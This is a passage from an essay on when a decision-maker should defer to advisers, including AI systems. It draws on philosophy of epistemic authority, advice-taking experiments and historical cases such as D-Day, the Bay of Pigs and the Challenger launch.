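The domain condition covers the earlier case of a grocery record applied to medical devices. If the director's adviser is a general-purpose language model, she may find that nobody has validated it on launch dates, in which case the default does not apply. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify, but he thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation.

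The bias condition is rather crude, since a known bias can make some advice more useful, as with the overcautious system described earlier. Lange's wording allows the director to "revisit" deference but gives no method for doing so.

Disagreement is easy to find. If she asks three systems to choose between two dates, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, all three will agree only 52% of the time. In the other 48% of cases she would have a reason not to defer, even though the majority would be right in 80% of them. She could also keep asking until some system recommends March.

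The distributor's confidential warning clearly meets the condition about new evidence, and Lange allows her either to tell the system or to weigh the warning herself. But he doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be. A remark from one customer would meet the condition just as easily, and almost any principal can think of something the system hasn't heard.

In practice, Lange's rule is close to Grundmann's version of preemption. Both apply only within the authority's domain, and both let the director use evidence that the authority lacked or point to other experts who disagree. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange tells her to defer, and her own reasons affect the answer no more than under preemption. In the example with costs of 10 and 3, she would launch in March on either view. Lange describes the recommendation as one reason to combine with hers, but his rule combines them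 only in the exceptional cases. The main difference is that she has to keep forming her own view to notice an exception, which Lange hopes will also preserve her skills.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange's rule applies only to systems that count as epistemic authorities (authorities on what to believe), and philosophers disagree about whether any do. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for its judgements. Others require only that it be better placed to supply reliable knowledge. Lange favours the less demanding accounts because some systems already seem to serve as authorities. Zagzebski was willing to call satellite navigation authoritative, though she thinks trust between people adds something a device lacks.

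An argument from the philosophy of medicine supports the opposite conclusion. It starts from the claim that doctors owe their authority to a scientific method that looks for causes, whereas medical AI uses a different method and finds statistical correlations. On this view, AI should remain a tool in doctors' hands as long as they want to know causes as well. The argument is stronger for questions about what would happen if someone acted differently. If a system finds that March launches sell best, the reason may only be that strong companies launch in March, so the director learns little about what would happen if she moved her own date. The correlation may be enough for an investor who only wants to forecast which companies will sell most.

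Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and human experts against a critic, Boisseau. They argue that the analogy only requires AI to be a potential source of authority and trust, not an expert, and that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Whether AI counts as an expert matters little for the director. She would be foolish to prefer her own guess at the temperature to a thermometer's reading, even though a thermometer has no beliefs.

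### Moral questions

The case for deferring usually rests on the adviser's track record, which is rarely available for moral questions. The director can check the company's accounts to see how a March launch sold, but has no comparable way to check whether it was right to sell a product with a small known fault. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argues that, unlike in other fields, we have no independent check on who gets moral questions right. If so, the director couldn't identify a moral expert even if one existed.

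Zagzebski disagrees in part. She holds that people can be justified in taking moral beliefs, like other beliefs, on authority, but can't acquire moral understanding that way. The director might be right that the sale is wrong without being able to say why, and she might not recognise the next such case. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, points out that a person who suspects her own bias can use moral advice to stop reasoning before she talks herself into what suits her. The director has some reason to seek such advice if her bonus depends on spring sales.

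On disputed questions, Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain and how well they listen, because a layperson can assess these qualities even when she can't tell who is right. This may work for the hospital ethics consultant Lackey has in mind, but it is a poor way to choose between language models, which can argue clearly and patiently for either answer.

Values also enter advice that looks purely factual. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, warns that expert opinion often contains values from outside the expert's field. A recommendation to wait may combine an estimate of how likely the fault is to injure someone with a judgement about how much risk customers should bear for the sake of spring sales. A good record on estimates doesn't give the system authority on that judgement, so the director should ask for the estimate separately.

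### Who answers for the decision

Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a colleague's word. The colleague is competent and the diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist hasn't seen the test results and can't answer the patient's questions. Lackey concludes that an expert shouldn't flatly assert something in her field, even if she knows it, unless she can respond to challenges. The director is in a similar position if she announces a delay to her board and the only reason she can give is that the system advised it.

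When the adviser is a person, some of this burden can pass to them. Jäger describes accounts of testimony on which a speaker invites a listener to take his word for something, and the listener may then refer challenges back to him. The oncologist can send her patient to her colleague. The director can ask the system for more reasons and pass them on, but the system has no job to lose if they are bad, and the decision is still hers. Lange also leaves "ultimate epistemic responsibility" with the user, who must be ready to step in when evidence shows that the system is wrong.

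The director can at least answer for her choice to rely on the system. If she checked its record on comparable products and told it about the distributor's warning, she can defend the delay even if March would have been the better date. If the board asks why she waited, it may be enough to say that the system is right more often than she is. That answer isn't enough if the board asks how she knows that waiting is right. Keren illustrates this with a man who believes a student on a subject where both are very likely to be wrong, because the student is slightly less likely to be wrong than he is. The man has followed the better judge available to him, but he still has no good reason for his belief.

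## Experiments on advice from people and from simple algorithms

Preemption requires the director to set her own reasons aside, which people in experiments seldom do. When they can revise an estimate after seeing someone else's, they move less than halfway toward it on average, and some don't move at all, even if the other person judges as well as they do.

Most of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor experiments described earlier. Participants might estimate the distance between two cities or the number of coins in a jar. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can calculate how accurate each participant would have been if they had given the advice more or less weight. But these experiments leave out much of what real advice involves. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 sets of data. Participants dealt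 with the adviser through a computer in 111 of them and met face to face in only two. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) points out that most of these experiments don't involve advice in the ordinary sense, because nobody gave the opinion in order to help the participant.

### How far people move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgement task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Participants took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, and how much they took depended on the gap in experience. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject an offer of help completely.

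Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. Harvey and Fischer interpret this as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. Higher stakes don't make an adviser more accurate, so this extra deference improves a decision only if the person deciding would otherwise have given the advice too little weight.

Bailey and colleagues pooled studies with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and how individualistic the participants' culture was made no detectable difference, although few of the studies included children or people over 65.

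The true average may be lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record. Experimenters also typically record a weight of 0 when someone moves away from the advice, which pushes the average up.

An average weight of 0.39 on advice is too low if the adviser is as accurate as the participant, since the best weight is then 0.5. But *Context of advice*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, notes that many experiments use expert advisers, who deserve more than half the weight. The average alone therefore doesn't show how much people underweight advice.

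Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, directly measured how far the weight people give advice falls short of the ideal. In two experiments, 89 people watched a field of moving dots for half a second and marked the direction they thought the dots were drifting. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence level, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the ideal weight for their advice was about 0.5, but participants in the first experiment gave it a weight of 0.36.

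In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's before each set of rounds. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.35. People evidently need more than an adviser's track record to use its advice well.

The best adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participants. Its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points in the first experiment, but they still finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below an ideal user of the same information. With the least accurate adviser, they did about as well as the ideal user. Underweighting the advice therefore reduced their accuracy most when the advice was good.

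### Choosing one estimate instead of averaging

How much accuracy people lose also depends on how they arrive at an average weight of 0.39. Suppose the director and a colleague forecast sales equally well, each with a typical error of 60 units, and their errors are uncorrelated. The plain average of their forecasts has a typical error of 42. If the director always moves 39% of the way towards her colleague's figure, her typical error is 43. If she instead adopts his figure in 39% of cases and ignores it in the rest, regardless of who is closer, her average weight of advice is still 0.39, but her typical error is 60.

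*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that participants often chose one of the two estimates outright, usually their own, when averaging the two would have made them more accurate. Much of this behaviour is hidden in the averages usually reported.

Averaging looks more common in a larger analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, which covered over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised between their own judgement and the advice more often than they declined the advice or adopted it fully. In some studies, however, they declined advice more often than they compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare throughout. The studies and participants differed so much that no single weight on advice describes a typical person.

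People seem to know how to average estimates. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011), some participants revised their own estimates after seeing another person's, while others combined the estimates of two other people. Both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy. Participants combining other people's estimates averaged them, but those revising their own often ignored the advice.

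People underweight advice more as the number of advisers grows. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, two advisers should together receive two thirds of the weight and eight should receive eight ninths. A director who always gives her advisers a combined weight of 40% therefore falls further below the best weight as she consults more of them.

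### Why people hold on to their own estimates

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) gives the best-known explanation for why people discount advice. It reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of what they would pay for it. It attributes the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions better than the reasons for their adviser's. The director knows why she expects to sell 200 units but has only the number 300 from her adviser, so her own figure seems better supported.

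Another explanation is anchoring, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes as staying too close to one's first estimate and thinking too little about the advice. Yaniv et al. found that people made better use of others' estimates when they were prevented from forming an opinion first. This fits both explanations, since someone with no first estimate has no anchor and no reasons of her own to favour.

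People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than their advisers. But in the first dot experiment, participants gave advice a weight of only 0.36 even though they rated their advisers about as accurate as themselves (56% and 55% on average). Soll and Mannes compared this explanation with the one about access to reasons and concluded that neither adequately explains the results.

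*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) attributes discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice. This helps predict who will discount advice most, but it does not explain why people trust an adviser less than themselves when they have no evidence that the adviser is worse.

Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that does harm only in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that being too trusting can turn out very badly in the rest of their lives. The consultant who wanted a late launch is one example of what they have to guard against. The dot experiments can't rule this explanation out, because participants may have brought the habit with them even though the advisers were openly artificial, had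 no aims of their own and so gave no reason for suspicion.

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. If the director lacks her adviser's reasons, he can give them to her. If she is anchored, she might do better to look at the forecasts before settling on a figure, but she would then lose the independent first estimate that makes averaging worthwhile.

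### Power

Principals usually have power over the people who advise them, and power appears to make people discount advice more. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, a survey, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily those professionals took advice. In the second, participants completed an advice-taking task and reported their power and confidence. In the last two, the researchers manipulated power experimentally.

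People with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the fourth study, the participants with more power also made less accurate final judgements.

The survey alone could not have shown that power makes people take less advice, because companies may promote people who judge well, and such people would be right to take less advice. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned power without regard to skill. But they can't show how large the effect is in someone who has run a company for ten years. That person may have become a better judge, or may only have heard less disagreement.

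The finding means that a principal's confidence is a poor guide to whether to defer. The director's 90% confidence in March may come partly from knowing the market and partly from being in charge, but only her knowledge of the market makes her more likely to be right.

### Confident advisers

When people can't judge the content of advice, they often go by how sure the adviser sounds, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), in *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System*, found that people were more likely to follow an adviser who expressed more confidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked participants to compare two hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. Participants preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities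 and thought he knew more, even though he was overconfident.

Participants in the dot experiments showed the same preference, although they had much better information. Some advisers reported 20 points more confidence on average than the participant, and others 20 points less, but all were equally accurate. An ideal user would have corrected for these differences in confidence. Participants corrected too little and gave the confident advisers extra weight, even in the second experiment, where the researchers had shown them each adviser's accuracy and average confidence side by side.

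In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors evaluate witnesses who turned out to be wrong about a detail. The error hurt the credibility of witnesses who had been sure of that detail more than that of witnesses who had expressed doubt, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. People apparently judge whether speakers know the limits of their own knowledge, when they can find out.

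The penalty for overconfidence depends on how the adviser expressed it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) let participants learn how well overconfident and cautious people had actually performed. Overconfident people who had said they would do well lost standing, but those who had conveyed confidence only by their manner were still rated above the cautious people, presumably because they had made no claim that anyone could check against the results. The director should therefore ask a confident consultant for a number, which she can later compare with the result.

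### When confidence is a sound cue

Confidence is worth following if the adviser is more confident when right than when wrong. In the earlier example, the director followed the system when it sounded confident and took the other option when it hedged. She made 58 right decisions in 100 because the system's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Suppose instead that the system is right in 63 of its 70 confident recommendations and 7 of its 30 hedged ones, so that it is still right 70 times in 100. The director would then be right 63 times when she followed it and 23 times when she took the other option, for a total of 86, compared with 70 if she always followed the system.

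To decide which recommendations to reject, a person needs the system's confidence to correlate strongly with its accuracy from one case to the next, a property Zonca and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. Good calibration is not enough. A system that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the person decide which recommendations to reject.

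People find it hard to detect whether an adviser's confidence tracks its accuracy. The correlation between the two was about 0.7 for one artificial adviser and zero for another. After 54 rounds with each, with feedback every round, participants' ratings of how well confidence tracked accuracy didn't differ reliably between the advisers. The informative adviser raised participants' accuracy by 11 points, but an ideal user would have gained another 8. When the researchers described the difference with a graph, the gain rose to 15 points and the shortfall fell to 6. A director who launches four products a year would need more than a decade to see 54 outcomes, so she is unlikely to learn from experience when to trust her adviser's confidence.

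People may learn whether an adviser is good overall, and they usually rely more on advisers who have proved accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some earlier experiments found people can adjust their reliance even without feedback, for instance when an adviser's guesses are much worse than their own. In such cases they can recognise bad advice by comparing it with what they know, but this doesn't help on subjects where they know little.

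### Fluent delivery

Ease of reading can also affect belief. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly merged with it. People judged the statements true slightly more often when they were easier to read.

Shah and Oppenheimer (2007), in *Easy does it*, extended this from belief to the weighing of evidence. Participants gave more weight to a consumer review when its font was clear, and to financial information when it came from a brokerage firm with an easily pronounced name. Neither the font nor the name is evidence of the information's quality. They may matter most to people who, like many users of advice, don't know how reliable their sources are and have little else to judge them by.

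A smooth speaker can also make people feel that they have learned more than they have. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) filmed a lecturer giving the same short explanation twice, once standing upright, keeping eye contact and speaking without notes, and once hunched over her notes and reading haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more than those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) reported a similar result in *Instructor Fluency Leads to Higher Confidence in Learning, but Not Better Learning*.

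Other claims about fluency have held up less well. A small early experiment suggested that people reason more carefully when a problem is hard to read, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no such benefit. The director therefore can't protect herself from slick advice by making the consultant's report harder to read.

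The evidence on fluency is also less direct than the evidence on confidence. A participant risks nothing by believing that Osorno is in Chile, and students who overestimate their memory of a lecture have not overruled their own judgement. Shah and Oppenheimer's study comes closest to testing deference, but its participants were weighing other people's information and had no prior view to give up.

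### Simple algorithms

Long before language models, psychologists compared human judgement with simple statistical formulas, such as one that predicts a student's grades from test scores. These formulas often predict better than people do, so it matters whether people will use them.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

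Some of this reaction would be reasonable. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, and a rational principal would often judge them this way. Suppose the director doesn't know whether a model is right 80% of the time or only 50%. A correct forecast is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from the better model, while a wrong one is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times as likely from the worse model. So it takes about two correct forecasts to make up for one error.

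But a single error seldom justifies abandoning a model. If she starts out 90% sure that it is the better one, after one mistake she should still expect it to be right about 73% of the time, which beats her own 70%. Her estimate would fall below her own accuracy, to about 68%, only after a second mistake in a row. This reasoning also doesn't justify abandoning the model for participants who had watched it outperform the alternative over many forecasts.

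Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave participants numerical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and predicting a song's popularity.

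The two papers differ in what participants had seen and what they were choosing between. Logg and colleagues' participants had usually not watched the algorithm fail. They preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, but this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to the director's position.

In Logg and colleagues' final experiment, professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, attribute this pattern mainly to how competent people feel, and See and colleagues explain the effect of power the same way.

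Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed the data by separating the decision to accept or reject advice outright from the decision about how far to move towards it. Algorithm appreciation came from the first decision. Both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm, but when they compromised between the advice and their own estimate, the source made little difference. This is less reassuring than a general willingness to listen to algorithms would be, because people who adopt a forecast outright lose the benefit of averaging it with their own.

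Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, reviewed the conflicting experiments and concluded that people's reactions depend on such things as how well the algorithm performs, whether it decides or only advises, and how expert the human alternative is, rather than on a general attitude for or against algorithms. The same may hold for newer systems. Jones and colleagues found that people relied on language models more than on human advisers, but that reliance fell once feedback exposed errors.

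## Historical cases of leaders and their subordinates

Participants in most advice experiments answered minor questions on a computer and had little to lose. Leaders have had to make one-off decisions with lives at stake, advised by subordinates they knew. Archives and official inquiries document some of these decisions well enough to show what the leader thought beforehand, what the subordinate recommended and how well the subordinate argued for it.

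### Eisenhower and his forecasters, June 1944

General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied invasion of France, planned to land in Normandy on 5 June 1944. The moon and tides were right for a landing only from 5 to 7 June, and the next suitable tides came two weeks later. If he missed those dates, some 150,000 men would have to wait in their camps, and the Germans might discover the plan. He had no forecast of his own and relied on his chief meteorologist, Group Captain James Stagg.

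Eisenhower's staff had tested Stagg's forecasts in advance. According to the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story*, Stagg had to forecast the weather every Monday for an imaginary landing that Thursday, then compare his forecast with the actual weather. Lawrence Hogben, one of the six forecasters who supplied Stagg with predictions, recalled that their five-day forecasts in May were terrible, but that Eisenhower received 18 two-day forecasts of suitable weather that proved substantially correct. Eisenhower therefore knew that he should decide about two days before the landing. He knew less about how far to trust a two-day forecast in June, because May had been mostly fine and predicting fine weather every day would also have scored well.

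Stagg was not a forecaster himself. He relied on six forecasters, who worked in three rival teams. The Americans looked for old weather charts that resembled the current one and claimed to be able to forecast five days ahead. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, used upper-air measurements and distrusted any forecast beyond 48 hours. The Royal Navy had its own team. On Saturday 3 June the Americans favoured landing on Monday the 5th, and both British teams opposed it. Stagg sided with the British. That evening he told Eisenhower to expect complete cloud cover and gusts of up to 39 mph, although the sky above the headquarters was clear. By early Sunday the Americans had given way. Eisenhower asked his commanders whether anyone disagreed, heard no objection and postponed the landing by a day. The storm arrived on Monday at about the predicted time.

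On Sunday evening Stagg forecast a short improvement for Tuesday the 6th, which contradicted the weather outside. The commanders disagreed about whether to risk it, but Eisenhower gave a provisional order to go. He confirmed it early on Monday, while it was raining hard. According to Prologue Magazine, his land, sea and air commanders had all said go by then.

The landing succeeded, but the forecast was partly wrong. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary of Persson's *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, the ridge of fair weather the forecasters expected never arrived. The old storm lingered instead, which lifted the clouds but left winds of 13 to 24 mph. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the wind also piled water onto the beaches, so the troops lost the advantage of landing at low tide.

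Waiting until 19 June, the next possible date, would have been worse, though Eisenhower couldn't have known it. The forecasters had argued bitterly for days before giving a roughly correct forecast for the landings, but on 17 June they unanimously predicted calm weather for the 19th. Instead, a gale blew up and destroyed one of the army's two artificial harbours. The Met Office's *D-Day* recounts that when Stagg later pointed out what a delay would have meant, Eisenhower thanked "the Gods of war".

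Historians still disagree about who deserves credit for the D-Day forecast. *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (Fleming, 2004) shows that the forecasters' own accounts conflict, and that Irving Krick of the American team maintained as late as 1984 that a landing on 5 June would have succeeded. Hogben credits the use of more than one forecasting team. He argues that the Americans alone might have sent the army into the storm on Monday 5 June, and that the Met Office alone might have rejected Tuesday 6 June as well. Eisenhower's deputy, Air Marshal Tedder, also asked how confident the forecasters were, which some later leaders neglected to do.

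### Wilhelm I and Bismarck, July 1866

After Prussia beat Austria at Königgrätz in July 1866, King Wilhelm I wanted to take territory from the losers. His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, wanted peace at once on terms Austria would accept. By his own account in *Memoirs* (Bismarck, 1906), Bismarck was alone in this view at a council of war on 23 July, and the king sided with the generals. Bismarck went into the next room and wept, then wrote down his reasons and asked the king to release him from office if the war continued.

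Bismarck had good reasons for sparing Austria. It might one day become an ally if spared, but would join France or any other enemy of Prussia if it wanted revenge. Prussia could not govern Vienna and had little use for Austrian provinces. Two colonels had just reported that cholera had left barely half of their men fit for service, and Bismarck expected worse in Hungary in August. He also discusses the danger of French interference after the battle in *Gedanken und Erinnerungen* (Bismarck, 1905), the German edition of his memoirs. Wilhelm did not object to the political and military case, but insisted that the chief culprit could not go unpunished. Bismarck replied that they were not there to sit in judgement.

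Wilhelm and Bismarck disagreed more about the purpose of the war with Austria than about the facts. Wilhelm had reason to trust Bismarck's judgement on whether Austria would seek revenge, but Bismarck had no special authority on whether Austria deserved punishment.

Wilhelm also didn't exactly defer, because he yielded when he needed to keep his minister, not because he had concluded that Bismarck was more likely to be right. He gave way after his son, the crown prince, took Bismarck's side, and he complained in writing that Bismarck had deserted him in the face of the enemy.

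The peace served Prussia well. Austria stayed neutral when Prussia fought France in 1870, and became Germany's ally in 1879. Wilhelm had been especially reluctant to spare Saxony, which had fought on Austria's side and which he considered a legitimate trophy, but German History in Documents and Images notes that its kings proved loyal allies. However, the vivid account of the quarrel comes from Bismarck, who won it, wrote about it decades later, and had no reason to make the generals' case look stronger.

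### Truman and MacArthur, October 1950

In the autumn of 1950 General Douglas MacArthur was leading United Nations forces north through Korea towards the Chinese border. At the start of October China had warned, through India's ambassador in Beijing, that it would enter the war if American troops crossed into North Korea. President Harry Truman later wrote that he had doubted the ambassador's impartiality, but he was concerned enough to raise the matter when he met MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October.

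General Omar Bradley compiled *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (1950) from notes taken by the Washington party. Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference. "Very little," MacArthur answered. He said China had 300,000 men in Manchuria but could get only 50,000 or 60,000 across the Yalu River, and that American aircraft would slaughter them if they tried to move south. He then explained why Russian aircraft and Chinese infantry would work badly together. As soon as he finished, one of Truman's advisers asked about war criminals, and the talk turned to a peace treaty with Japan. In a public statement, Truman praised the "very complete unanimity of view" that had allowed them to finish quickly (Truman Library, 1950).

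MacArthur had answered a question about what China would do mostly with facts about what it could do. His reputation made people more likely to trust his answer. A month earlier he had landed troops at Inchon, far behind the enemy's lines, despite the doubts of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), and the landing had been a great success. But that success showed he could plan a landing, which is a different skill from judging Chinese intentions. He also had an interest in the answer, because he wanted to finish the war and hoped to have one of his armies back in Japan by Christmas.

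Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu within days. In late November they attacked with several times as many men as MacArthur had thought possible and drove the UN forces out of North Korea.

It's doubtful that Truman deferred at all, since MacArthur told him what he already half believed. Three days before the meeting, the CIA had also judged a full-scale Chinese intervention improbable that year. But a second opinion added little if both rested on the assumption that a country so much weaker would not dare to fight.

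Later accounts made MacArthur sound more certain. The World War II Database's *Truman's Secretary's Memo of Truman-MacArthur Meeting at Wake* (1950) is dated 25 November, when Chinese troops were already fighting in Korea. In this version, MacArthur privately assured the president that the Chinese would not attack. He may well have said both this and that the chance was "very little". But "very little" could mean 2% or 20%, and at 20% Truman might have halted the advance well short of the border.

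### Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs, 1961

When President John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. *Summary of Print Volume X*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, follows his doubts about the plan almost week by week. He wanted Castro gone and feared that critics would blame him for giving up the chance if he disbanded the exiles, but he did not want to draw the United States openly into a war.

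Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, did the most to push the Bay of Pigs invasion plan forward. He had managed the U-2 spy plane project with great success, and much of his reputation now depended on the invasion. He argued that Castro was growing stronger every day and that the CIA could not hold the exiles together beyond early April. Both claims may have been true, but accepting them left Kennedy little time to examine the rest of the case. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred to delay, and Senator William Fulbright argued against the whole plan in front of Kennedy.

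In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Joint Chiefs gave the plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba "a fair chance of ultimate success". But they said the landing would ultimately need a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, called the supply arrangements "marginal at best", and had only second- and third-hand information about how well the exiles could fight. According to Peter Wyden's 1979 history, *Bay of Pigs*, the officer responsible for the evaluation had meant odds of about three to one against, a figure that does not appear in the memorandum.

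Then Kennedy changed the plan. The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, from which defeated exiles could retreat into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 11 March Kennedy asked for something less obviously American. Four days later the CIA proposed a swampy coast about 100 miles to the west, the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs called it feasible but less promising, and warned that few Cubans might be able to reach it to help. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the exiles could still disappear into the countryside, and Bissell told him that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet the inquiry that followed found that a supposed guerrilla fallback had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials. That finding is hard to reconcile with Bissell's answer unless Kennedy never understood what it meant.

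On 13 April the exiles' principal military adviser, a marine colonel, telegraphed that his recent observations had increased his confidence and that he expected Castro's overthrow. The telegram largely settled Kennedy's doubts, as the confidence heuristic would predict. The colonel knew the brigade well, but the Chiefs had judged that success depended on an uprising, and he could not tell from a training camp in Guatemala whether one was likely.

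On 16 April, on Rusk's advice, Kennedy called off the air strikes planned for the next dawn, which would have exposed the American role. Rusk offered Bissell and the CIA's deputy director, General Charles Cabell, the chance to speak to the president, but they saw no point in taking the matter to him. Cabell's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* records that before dawn he did ask Kennedy for air cover to protect the ships, and that Kennedy refused. Castro's remaining aircraft sank two of the ships, one carrying ten days of reserve ammunition. The exiles surrendered on 19 April.

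*Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (Office of the Historian, 1961) gives the inquiry's findings on the immediate causes. It calls the cancelled strikes probably the most serious of the restraints on the exiles' air force, and criticises the failure to explain the military consequences to Kennedy forcefully enough. According to an agency history held by the National Security Archive, Jacob Esterline, a CIA planner, complained that people who didn't understand the subject had set aside the professionals' decisions. But the strikes might not have saved the landing. By the Chiefs' count, Castro had 32,000 soldiers and police and at least 200,000 militia, and no general uprising came.

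Kennedy approved Bissell's operation but removed, one after another, things its planners thought it needed. The "fair chance" assessment therefore applied to a different plan from the one he approved. Bissell went along with the changes, as Dessein's model would predict of an adviser who faces a veto.

### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs, October 1962

Eighteen months later, on 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first he was inclined to bomb them. By the time he met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October, he was leaning towards a naval blockade. The Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise air attack. General Curtis LeMay of the air force likened a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. He predicted that the Soviet Union would not retaliate, but Kennedy expected it to move against West Berlin.

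The Chiefs knew far more than Kennedy about air attacks, but their expertise did not extend to predicting what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would do next, which was what they and Kennedy disagreed about most. Kennedy also checked their military advice. On 21 October he questioned the general who would have commanded the strike, and the general could not promise to destroy all the missiles. The next day Kennedy announced the blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

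Americans learned only decades later that the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons and far more troops than the CIA had estimated. The Chiefs' advice to attack therefore looks more dangerous now than it could have looked to Kennedy and his advisers. The peaceful ending does not prove that Kennedy chose well, since the blockade could also have led to war. The better defence of his choice is that he could still order an air strike if the blockade failed, but could not undo one.

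### The Challenger launch, January 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Rubber seals kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape. The engineers expected the seals to be below 30°F. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had let the most gas past a seal. Thiokol's managers supported the engineers at first. When NASA's managers criticised the engineers' argument, Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

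The engineers who asked to delay the Challenger launch gained nothing by asking. Their managers had more at stake, and the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, concluded that the managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' objection.

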